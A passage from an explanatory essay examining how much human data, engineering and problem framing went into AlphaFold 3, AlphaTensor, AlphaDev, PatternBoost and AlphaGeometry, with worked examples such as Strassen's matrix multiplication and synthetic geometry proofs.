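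This change removed much of the geometry that people had built into AlphaFold 2. The old structure module handled a protein the same way however it was rotated, and represented each amino acid as a rigid frame with adjustable angles. AlphaFold 3 has neither feature and works directly on atoms.

The switch to diffusion made AlphaFold 3 prone to inventing plausible structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues corrected this by training it on predictions from an earlier system, AlphaFold-Multimer, which usually represented such regions as long, loose loops.

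The amount of synthetic data also grew. seongokryu counts about 41 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 in AlphaFold 3's training set, along with smaller sets predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 itself. Experimental structures still made up roughly half of the examples drawn during training. The network learned to estimate its own errors only from experimental structures, because this training requires a true structure for comparison.

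In OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, about 97% of the training data is synthetic. The SeedFold paper, on a similar model, reports that accuracy within proteins fell immediately when such data was removed partway through training. It suggests that a diffusion network has to learn from examples the geometry that was built into AlphaFold 2. This is the trade-off in Marcus's argument about AlphaZero, where built-in structure and experience can partly replace each other. The synthetic data still comes indirectly from the PDB, because the systems that generated it learned from the PDB.

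### Where relatives or structures are few

AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than about 100 brings only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the protein's rough shape, but not to refine it.

AlphaFold's developers reran it with smaller databases on the proteins from the 2020 structure-prediction contest. They measured accuracy with GDT, a score out of 100 for how much of a protein the prediction places close to its true position. Removing the Big Fantastic Database lowered the average by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify, another collection of environmental sequences, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points, so the average understates how much the data matter for proteins with few known relatives.

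Abramson and colleagues found a very similar dependence in AlphaFold 3, despite its simpler handling of alignments. Some of its abilities also peaked early in training and then declined, probably because the network was memorising the small number of relevant examples. For RNA, AlphaFold 3 did better than the best fully automated entry in the 2022 contest on the targets both had predicted, but it did not match the best entry that had help from human experts. Only ten RNA targets were public, too few for a reliable ranking.

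A shortage of examples also affects which shape the network predicts for a protein that has more than one. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closed when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. More generally, the PDB records static structures, and AlphaFold 3 doesn't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

### Learning from sequences and from simulated physics

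A protein language model uses the same sequence data differently. It learns to predict missing or later letters in a protein's sequence, as other language models do with words. If it can do this for proteins from across the tree of life, it must have learned patterns that evolution preserves, many of which depend on the proteins' structure.

*AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes ESMFold, which uses a protein language model to predict a structure from one sequence, with less need for an alignment. In effect, training stores some of the information about related proteins in the network's parameters. Sequences alone do not provide atomic coordinates, so a model of this kind still needs to train on known structures to learn to predict new ones.

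In May 2026 Biohub, a research organisation in California, released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures (Biohub, 2026). Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported that an atlas made with ESMFold2 greatly enlarged the known protein universe. The atlas's entries are predictions, so they add proteins to examine but no new measurements.

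Genome language models apply the method to DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. The term "language model" can be misleading for both protein and genome models, because nobody wrote a protein or a genome in order to be understood. Human genomes contain information about human bodies, and even a little about behaviour, but they contain no examples of people reasoning or judging answers.

Simulated physics is another source of training data. Molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces between atoms and move the atoms in tiny steps, producing a record of how a molecule might move. They are too slow to fold most proteins from a loose chain, but they can start from a known structure. seongokryu lists three collections of molecular dynamics data in the training set of Boltz-2, an open model that also predicts how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. These data supply information about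 movement that the PDB mostly lacks.

Boltz-2 depends heavily on people. About 60% of its training examples come from a category that combines experimental structures with molecular dynamics simulations, 30% are AlphaFold 2 predictions, and 10% are predictions by its predecessor, Boltz-1. The simulations also depend on equations and settings that scientists chose and adjusted to match experiments and more exact calculations.

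### Companies' private structures

The PDB has grown to more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have determined many more such structures and kept them secret. Apheris, a company in Berlin, runs a platform that lets them train a shared model without exchanging the structures. In this method, called federated learning, each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which the platform combines.

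DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's parameters confidential, and Understanding AI reports that drug companies funded OpenFold, an open system, partly to avoid depending on Google. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in October 2025 that five of these companies would train OpenFold3 on their private data.

The companies trained a shared model on 20,167 structures, mostly from drug research, and tested it on another 1,056. The share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*. Inc. Russia reports about 40% for Boltz-2 on the same test. The shared model also did better than versions that each company trained only on its own data.

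These results are preliminary, because no journal has reviewed the work and outside researchers can't freely test the model. The test structures also came from the participating companies, so some of the gain may come from training on the proteins and chemicals those companies study. Even so, the comparison suggests that the public archive, and not only the design of the networks, was limiting accuracy on drugs.

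In September 2026 four companies began a follow-up project on how tightly molecules bind. They are contributing structures, measurements of binding strength, and large records of molecules that failed to bind, which companies rarely share for training. Apheris expects the final models in early 2027.

### AlphaFold's tally

The PDB is the hardest item to classify. Experimenters determined its structures with instruments and did not predict them from sequences, but the structures resemble worked solutions because they are the correct answers to the prediction problem. They also include some human judgement, because experimenters had to interpret the data, for example by fitting a model of the atoms to an X-ray map. The table lists the structures as measurements because the network learns the positions of the atoms without being given the reasoning behind them.

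| Kind of human input | What AlphaFold 2 received | What changed in AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Match known structures, with extra penalties for impossible chemistry | Recover known structures from noise, without most of the chemical penalties |
| Hand-built engines and representations | Alignment software, built-in geometry, and a physics program to tidy the final structure | Simpler use of alignments and much less built-in geometry |
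| Chosen problems | Proteins that people chose to study or sequence | Also DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules |
| Measurements of nature | PDB structures up to April 2018 and billions of sequences | PDB structures up to September 2021 |
| Worked solutions | None, if structures count as measurements | None, on the same condition |
| General text | None | None |
| Judgement as feedback | None | None |

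Jumper and colleagues describe their final network as trained "from scratch", meaning only that it began with random parameters.

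## Did AlphaTensor and AlphaDev start from nothing?

AlphaFold needed measurements because its developers had no practical way to check a proposed fold, but DeepMind also built systems for problems where a computer can check any answer. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023) looked for faster programs to sort numbers. Both adapted AlphaZero, and DeepMind described both as discovering algorithms from scratch. That is a fair description of their main experiments, which used no examples of human-written algorithms, but people did a lot of the work of turning each problem into something AlphaZero's method could learn.

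### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, **A** and **B**, is to add two products for each of the four numbers in the result, **C**. For instance, *c*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁, where *a*₁₂ is the number in row 1, column 2 of **A**. The whole calculation takes eight multiplications.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven multiplications. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) lists his seven products. The last column of this table shows them worked out for a matrix **A** with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix **B** with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

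| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| *m*₂ | (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂) *b*₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| *m*₃ | *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| *m*₄ | *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| *m*₅ | (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂) *b*₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| *m*₆ | (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| *m*₇ | (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the result:

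- *c*₁₁ = *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇ = 19
- *c*₁₂ = *m*₃ + *m*₅ = 22
- *c*₂₁ = *m*₂ + *m*₄ = 43
- *c*₂₂ = *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆ = 50

The usual method gives the same four numbers. Strassen's products contain extra terms, but these cancel. For example, *m*₁ contains *a*₁₁*b*₂₂, which isn't part of *c*₁₁, and subtracting *m*₅ removes it.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is most useful when the entries are large matrices, which take far more work to multiply than to add. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this for *N*-by-*N* matrices makes the work grow roughly as *N*^2.81 instead of *N*³.

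### A multiplication method as a sum of simple tensors

A tensor, in this setting, is a three-dimensional block of numbers. The tensor for the 2-by-2 matrix multiplication **AB** = **C** has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 numbers, one for each combination of an entry from **A**, one from **B** and one from **C**. The number is 1 if the product of the **A** and **B** entries is one of the terms added to give the **C** entry, and 0 otherwise. The tensor contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

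Each of Strassen's products also corresponds to a tensor, which three short lists describe. List **u** gives the entries of **A** to add up, **v** does the same for **B**, and **w** gives the entries of **C** that the product goes into. For *m*₅, with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists are

**u** = (1, 1, 0, 0), **v** = (0, 0, 0, 1), **w** = (−1, 1, 0, 0).

Multiplying every number in **u** by every number in **v** and every number in **w** fills a 4 × 4 × 4 block, which mathematicians write as **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w** and call a rank-one tensor. If *R* of these blocks add up exactly to the matrix multiplication tensor *T*,

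*T* = **u**⁽¹⁾ ⊗ **v**⁽¹⁾ ⊗ **w**⁽¹⁾ + … + **u**⁽*ᴿ*⁾ ⊗ **v**⁽*ᴿ*⁾ ⊗ **w**⁽*ᴿ*⁾,

then they form a correct method with *R* multiplications. The smallest possible *R* is the tensor's rank, which is 7 for 2-by-2 matrices.

Finding a better method therefore means finding a shorter sum, and anyone can check a proposed sum by adding it up. The tensor itself gives the usual method, since each 1 in it is already a rank-one tensor. Shortening the sum is very hard, though. For 3-by-3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer give a record of 23 multiplications, set in 1976, while the best proven lower bound is 19.

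### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this search into a single-player game that starts with the tensor *T*. In each move, the player chooses three lists, **u**, **v** and **w**, and subtracts their rank-one tensor from what is left. The player aims to leave only zeros, at which point the moves form a correct method. The researchers limited the numbers in the lists to a fixed set, such as −2 to 2.

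A player loses one point per move, so Strassen's method would score −7 and the usual method −8. A player who runs out of moves also loses points equal to an estimate of how many more moves the remaining tensor could need. This gives partial credit for getting close and means a player can't gain by giving up.

Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor chooses moves using a tree search guided by a neural network. Most of the interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the network proposes a sample of moves for the search to examine. The network also predicts a range of possible final scores, and the search uses the average of the top quarter of that range because one excellent game matters more here than a good average.

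Fawzi and colleagues also gave the network worked examples, because learning from games alone would have been slow. Adding up rank-one tensors is much easier than breaking a tensor into them, so a program chose random lists of rank-one tensors, added up each list, and recorded the total with the list that produced it. This gave 5 million problems with known solutions, which the network learned to reproduce while it also played the real game. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than using either alone, even though the random tensors had different properties from the ones for matrix multiplication.

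These synthetic demonstrations are solutions that no person worked out. Unlike AlphaFold's synthetic data, which were predictions that could be wrong, they are always correct, because each tensor is made by adding up the known pieces that form its solution. That solution may not be the shortest one.

The researchers also used what mathematicians know about the problem's symmetries. A tensor can be rewritten in another basis, or coordinate system, without changing its rank. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 random bases as well as the original one, and it needed to succeed in only one of them. The order of the moves doesn't matter either, so the researchers made extra training examples by swapping moves in finished games. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetries of Go, but AlphaZero stopped using symmetry. AlphaTensor therefore contained more human knowledge about its problem than AlphaZero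 did, although it used no more human solutions.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor used one network for all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5, including rectangular ones, and training took about a week. It rediscovered Strassen's method and the 1976 method for 3-by-3 matrices, and it matched or improved the best known result for each of these sizes.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method used twice. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor's best method for this size still needed 49 multiplications, but the system found more than 14,000 truly different methods of that length, where mathematicians had known only one. It did improve some records in ordinary arithmetic, such as reducing the number of multiplications for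 a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. By combining its methods, the researchers also improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

In a different experiment, the researchers used AlphaTensor to find ways to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal, by a list of *n* numbers. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small *n*, extended it to every *n*, and proved that the general method works. This method needs about half as many multiplications as the best earlier one.

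Fawzi and colleagues also changed the reward to include running time on a particular chip. The methods AlphaTensor found for a graphics processor and for one of Google's chips ran faster than Strassen's, but each did less well on the other chip. The researchers say the fixed set of allowed numbers is a limitation because an efficient method might need a number outside it.

### A random walk catches up

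Kauers and Moosbauer soon improved some of AlphaTensor's records with a method that involves no learning. They start from a correct multiplication method and change it in small steps that keep it correct. If two rank-one tensors share a factor *x*, the following rearrangement, called a flip, leaves their sum the same:

*x* ⊗ *y* ⊗ *z* + *x* ⊗ *y*′ ⊗ *z*′ = *x* ⊗ (*y* + *y*′) ⊗ *z* + *x* ⊗ *y*′ ⊗ (*z*′ − *z*).

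A flip doesn't shorten the method, but after many flips two of the tensors may share two factors, and then they merge into one:

*x* ⊗ *y* ⊗ *z* + *x* ⊗ *y* ⊗ *z*′ = *x* ⊗ *y* ⊗ (*z* + *z*′).

Kauers and Moosbauer's program moves at random through a network they call the flip graph, which consists of matrix multiplication methods and the steps between them. Some steps lead to a method that needs one multiplication fewer. The program can take 100 million steps in minutes. For 3-by-3 matrices, more than 95% of walks that started from the usual method with 27 multiplications reached the record of 23 within 10 million steps.

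Kauers and Moosbauer announced their first results in the same month as AlphaTensor's paper, in a note titled *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022). The letters before "Algorithm" are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. The table compares the records from Kauers and Moosbauer's two papers with AlphaTensor's.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graph, 2022 |
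|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The 95 multiplications listed in the table for 5-by-5 matrices depended on AlphaTensor. Random walks from the usual method got no lower than 97, but walks from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method reached 95 within seconds. For 4-by-4 matrices, the walks reached 47 without AlphaTensor. Kauers and Moosbauer tried to convert more than 100,000 of these 47-multiplication methods to ordinary arithmetic, and every attempt failed at the first stage.

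These results make it harder to credit learning for all of AlphaTensor's success. Much of that success came from the tensor form of the problem, which people had worked out decades earlier and which a simple search could also use. Research on flip graphs remains active. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports better results for 207 matrix sizes, using steps that can change the size of the matrices during the search, and *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) moves the search to graphics processors. DeepMind's later system for such problems, AlphaEvolve, relies on language models.

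### AlphaDev's game

A computer's processor carries out simple instructions, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. Programmers usually write in a more convenient language, and a program called a compiler translates their code into these instructions, known as assembly instructions. AlphaDev writes assembly instructions directly.

AlphaDev's main task was to write routines that sort lists of three to five numbers. Programs that sort long lists usually break them into short ones, so they use these small routines repeatedly. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the task into another single-player game. The game begins with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The player sees the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on a set of test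 lists.

The reward depends on the program's correctness and speed. To check correctness, the system compares the program's outputs with properly sorted lists. Three numbers can arrive in only 13 different orders, counting ties, so testing all of them is easy. For speed, the system either penalises each extra instruction or measures how long the program takes to run, its latency. Length is a good guide to speed unless the program contains branches, which make it skip to different instructions depending on the data.

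Timing a program reliably is slow because other activity on the machine can delay the program. Mankowitz and colleagues repeated each measurement on several machines and used the fifth percentile, which is close to the fastest time, because nearly all interference slows a program down. They also trained AlphaDev to predict a program's latency, so they had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

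As with AlphaTensor, researchers narrowed AlphaDev's search. They excluded illegal moves, such as comparing two memory locations directly, and many redundant ones. For example, AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order and could read and write each one only once.

### What AlphaDev found

The table gives the number of instructions in AlphaDev's shortest programs and in the best human-written ones. A "variable" routine handles any list up to the given length, so it needs branches.

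| Routine | Best human program | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

When the researchers rewarded measured speed, AlphaDev's variable routines took about 4% to 6% less time than the human ones.

AlphaDev saved one instruction in sorting three numbers. In a walk-through on a personal web page, Justine (2023) shows that the earlier program is essentially three compare-and-swap steps of four instructions each, plus three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them, for a total of 18. AlphaDev's version omits one of the copying instructions. By that point the program has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smallest of A, B and C must be the smaller of A and B, and the program doesn't need C to find it. The researchers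 showed that 17 instructions is the minimum by checking roughly 10³² possible programs, which took more than three days. Such a check isn't feasible for four or more numbers.

Engineers translated AlphaDev's routines into C++ and added them to a widely used sorting library, LLVM's libc++. The announcement by Mankowitz and Michi (2023), *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, gives improvements of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 numbers. The detailed tables that Mankowitz and colleagues published with their paper show more mixed results for long lists. On one Intel processor, the new code sorted long lists of decimal numbers about 1% more slowly than the old code.

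The 70% figure also overstates what AlphaDev added to human knowledge. AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers was only as short as the best human one, yet the library's routine for four numbers took 57% to 75% less time after the change. Most of this gain probably came from replacing branching code with branchless code, which programmers already knew how to write. AlphaDev's discoveries for three and five numbers were new, but the library had not been using the best human programs.

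### Which experiments began with human code

Mankowitz and Michi wrote that AlphaDev worked by "starting from scratch rather than refining existing algorithms". Here "starting from scratch" means that each game began with an empty program, not that the network began with random parameters, though both were true of the main sorting experiments.

The researchers also built AlphaDev-S, a version of AlphaDev that replaced reinforcement learning with random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions, and usually kept the changes that improved it. They ran it once from an empty program and once from a correct, nearly optimal program based on human work.

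When AlphaDev-S started from an empty program, it did not find the best routine for any of the fixed lengths and found no solution for the variable ones. When it started from the nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev's results for three, four and five numbers with less computation. Its variable-length routines were slower than AlphaDev's, apparently because it stayed close to the program it started from. Starting from human code therefore helped when the best answer was nearby but limited the search when it was further away. Part of this may be specific to the random search, which was too slow to optimise latency directly and had to use program length instead.

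A variant of AlphaDev saved three, two and one instructions for lists of six, seven and eight numbers respectively. It also had some help in training, from what Mankowitz and colleagues call "sub-optimal, but correct demonstrations". They do not specify whether people or earlier runs produced these demonstrations, so the claim of learning from scratch is less secure for these lengths.

The researchers also tried AlphaDev on tasks other than sorting. It wrote a routine for decoding a compact number format that ran about three times as fast as the human version. The correctness test for this task used 80 inputs that people had selected to cover common uses, so human choices entered the training more directly than in sorting. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's solution took about 12% less time than a correct human one. It used 29 instructions instead of 13, but replaced slow multiplications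 with additions and subtractions. AlphaDev was also applied to hashing, which converts data into short codes for fast lookup. Mankowitz and Michi reported a routine that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, but did not describe how that run began.

### PatternBoost and the conditions for starting from scratch

An approach that needs less computation combines a simple search with a small network that learns from the search's results. Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024) used it in *PatternBoost* to look for mathematical objects with unusual properties. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains the method with the classic problem of finding the most lines that can join *n* points without any three points forming a triangle. For six points the answer is nine, with each of three points joined to each of the other three.

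PatternBoost starts with a search that takes some arrangement of lines, adds and removes lines to improve it, and keeps the best arrangements it finds. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then trains on these arrangements and generates similar ones, which become the starting points for the next round of search. The network never needs to see a solution that a person found. Charton and colleagues report that PatternBoost's performance varied across problems, but it found the best known solutions to several long-standing ones and a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years.

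AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and PatternBoost worked on problems with three useful features. The rules are exact, so a program can generate as many attempts as computing resources allow. Checking an attempt takes little computation compared with finding a good one. The result is a number, such as the count of multiplications, instructions or lines, so a system can detect small differences between attempts and improve gradually.

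The check can require much more computation as the problem grows. Testing every order takes 4,683 lists for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. Mankowitz and colleagues reduced these to 64 and 128 by proving that, for programs of this kind, testing lists of only 0s and 1s is enough. They based the proof on a principle that computer scientists already used for sorting. This human theorem made it practical to train the system without human solutions.

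These results support Shah's prediction that a system can outperform people in some scientific domains without modelling how people think. A network couldn't learn that from a matrix multiplication tensor or a list of processor instructions. The results don't test his other prediction, that general scientific reasoning will come from learning from people, because people had already reduced each problem to a game with a score.

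### The two tallies

The entry for chosen problems is the most debatable. People picked the matrix sizes and the routines, so strictly they are human data. But there were few of them, and picking sorting or 4-by-4 matrices is more like picking Go as the game to play than like collecting thousands of competition questions.

| Kind of human input | What AlphaTensor received | What AlphaDev received |
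|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Reach a tensor of zeros in as few moves as possible, or find a method that runs fast on a given chip | Produce correct outputs with few instructions or low latency |
| Hand-built engines and representations | The tensor form of the problem, a tree search, a set of allowed numbers, and known symmetries | The processor's instructions, a tree search, and rules excluding illegal or redundant moves |
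| Chosen problems | Matrix sizes up to 5×5 and a few related operations; a program made the 5 million random tensors | A few routines worth speeding up, one contest problem, and 80 selected test inputs for the number decoder |
| Measurements of nature | None | None; the system timed its own programs |
| Worked solutions | None from people; a program made the demonstrations | None for the main sorting routines; demonstrations of unspecified origin for six to eight numbers |
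| General text | None | None |
| Judgement as feedback | None | None |

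## Was AlphaGeometry trained without human demonstrations?

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry, learned entirely from examples that a program had made, whereas AlphaTensor learned only partly from such examples. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested AlphaGeometry on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Their title is accurate, because the network never trained on a proof or a problem that a person had written. But people wrote the software that made its training examples, and that software also carries out every deduction in its proofs. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, included a model that had learned from human mathematical text.

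Trinh and colleagues used synthetic data because they had almost no other training data. A network that learns to prove theorems needs proofs that a computer can check, and experts have to translate human proofs into that form. Few geometry proofs exist in Lean, a widely used formal language for writing such proofs, because geometry is unusually hard to translate.

### The engine and the language model

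AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic deduction engine with a small language model. The engine applies fixed rules to a set of facts and adds every new fact that follows, while the language model suggests extra points to draw. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until they produce nothing new. It doesn't reach the goal.
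2. The language model receives the problem as a string of symbols and suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because they share AD, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

If the engine still can't finish, the model suggests another point, and this repeats for up to 16 rounds. The program follows many sequences of suggestions in parallel and keeps the 512 that the model rates most likely.

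The hard part of this proof is thinking to add the point D. The engine can list what follows from the points already in the diagram, but there is no limit to the points someone could add. Earlier geometry programs chose which points to add with templates that people had written. One template applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. It extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA.

The engine has a geometric half, made of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and an algebraic half. The algebraic half writes the statement that angle ABC equals angle XYZ as

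*s*(AB) − *s*(BC) = *s*(XY) − *s*(YZ),

where *s*(AB) is the angle between line AB and a fixed direction. Logarithms turn equal ratios of lengths into equations of the same form. The engine then solves the equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations. For example, from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c*, *b* − *c* = *c* − *e* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, it finds that *b* = *d*. The first two equations space *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* evenly, and the last puts *d* halfway between *a* and *c*, where *b* already is. Each half passes its new facts to the other until neither can add any more, which usually takes a few seconds.

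### A hundred million synthetic theorems

To train the language model, Trinh and colleagues needed many proofs that add a useful point. They produced them by working backwards.

1. A program builds a random diagram from a catalogue of construction steps, such as taking the centroid of a triangle.
2. The engine deduces every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, a traceback procedure finds the starting facts and the deductions that its proof needs.
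4. The program checks which of the points in the proof are also needed to state the fact. It moves the others out of the problem and into the solution, as auxiliary points.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC and a point H, with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. It also contains the points D and E where BH and CH meet those sides. The engine deduces, among other facts, that HA is perpendicular to BC, which means that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. The proof uses D and E, for instance by showing that B, C, D and E lie on a circle. But D and E aren't needed to draw HA or BC, so the training example leaves them out of the problem statement, and its solution begins by constructing them.

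Removing points from a finished proof is much easier than working out which ones to add. AlphaTensor's developers had used the same kind of asymmetry to make practice problems by adding up tensors.

Some proofs include unnecessary auxiliary points. To remove them, the program discards each subset of the auxiliary points in turn and reruns the engine to check whether it can still prove the theorem.

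Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of starting facts on 100,000 processors over 72 hours. They got about 500 million proofs and kept 100 million after removing duplicates. About 9 million of these add at least one point to the diagram. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem. The random diagrams tend to lack the symmetry that people like in a theorem. None of the test problems appeared in the data, although nearly 20 problems from an older collection of textbook exercises and famous theorems did.

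The language model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It started from random parameters and trained first on all 100 million proofs, then on the 9 million that add a point to the diagram. Trinh and colleagues call the first stage pretraining, but it involved no human text. AlphaGeometry did not use reinforcement learning. Its network learned by imitating examples, as one of AlphaGo's networks did with human games, but a program generated all of AlphaGeometry's examples.

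### Thirty olympiad problems

For their main test, Trinh and colleagues took IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards and kept the 30 that their formal language could express. This excluded geometric inequalities, for example.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure and the previous best | 10 |
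| Full engine (geometric rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with points from human-designed templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The full engine solves 14 problems, half of them because of the algebra that Trinh and colleagues added. Adding the trained language model solves 11 more. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of human text, but adding its suggestions instead solves only one more. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) similarly reports modest gains from prompting the later models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for constructions, mostly on easier problems that need at most one extra point.

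Trinh and colleagues also tested weaker versions of AlphaGeometry. Without pretraining, it solved 21 problems, so the model apparently chooses better points when it has first learned what the engine can deduce by itself. Without the second stage of training, it solved 23. It also solved 21 when trained on only a fifth of the data, when keeping 8 sequences of suggestions instead of 512, and when allowed 2 rounds instead of 16.

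A coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for the proofs of the 2000 and 2015 problems. The traceback procedure showed that one condition in the translated version of a 2004 problem was unnecessary, which gave a more general theorem.

One of the 25 proofs is wrong, according to Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. A step in the proof of the first problem from 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line without having proved it. Duan and colleagues suspect a mistake in AlphaGeometry's code and count 24 solutions. The error barely changes the score, but it shows that a programming mistake can make a verifier accept an invalid proof.

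### What people supplied

AlphaGeometry's geometric rules came from earlier researchers in automated geometry, including Shang-Ching Chou, who had assembled 75 of them for an older solver. These rules contain much more human knowledge than the rules of Go, since many are theorems about circles and triangles. The formal language is adapted from earlier geometry programs, and the algebra extends a procedure from another such program.

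The catalogue of constructions also comes from human mathematics. Trinh and colleagues attribute the rediscovery of well-known theorems partly to its composite steps, such as taking a centroid or an excentre (the centre of a circle that touches one side of a triangle and the extensions of the other two). These steps make random sampling more likely to produce objects that geometers had already found worth naming.

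People also translated each of the 30 test problems into the formal language. AlphaGeometry needed these translations to attempt the problems, but they weren't training data.

AlphaGeometry used no human data by the strict definition. Human expertise clearly did reach its training set through a hand-built engine, because the engine's designers decided which kinds of reasoning the synthetic proofs could contain. AlphaGeometry also could not have formed a model of humans, since its training data consisted entirely of formal statements about points, lengths and angles.

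### How AlphaGeometry 2 is based on Gemini

AlphaGeometry 2 has a richer formal language, a much faster engine and a larger language model than AlphaGeometry. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested it on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they turned into 50 problems. They could not express six of the 50 in the formal language and counted them as unsolved.

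| System | All 50 problems | Original 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry 1 | 27 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaGeometry 1's setup | 38 | 28 |
| Average human gold medallist | 40.9 | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 42 | 30 |

It also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the olympiad but that were never used. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad within 30 seconds, and that its joint entry with DeepMind's AlphaProof finished one point below the gold threshold.

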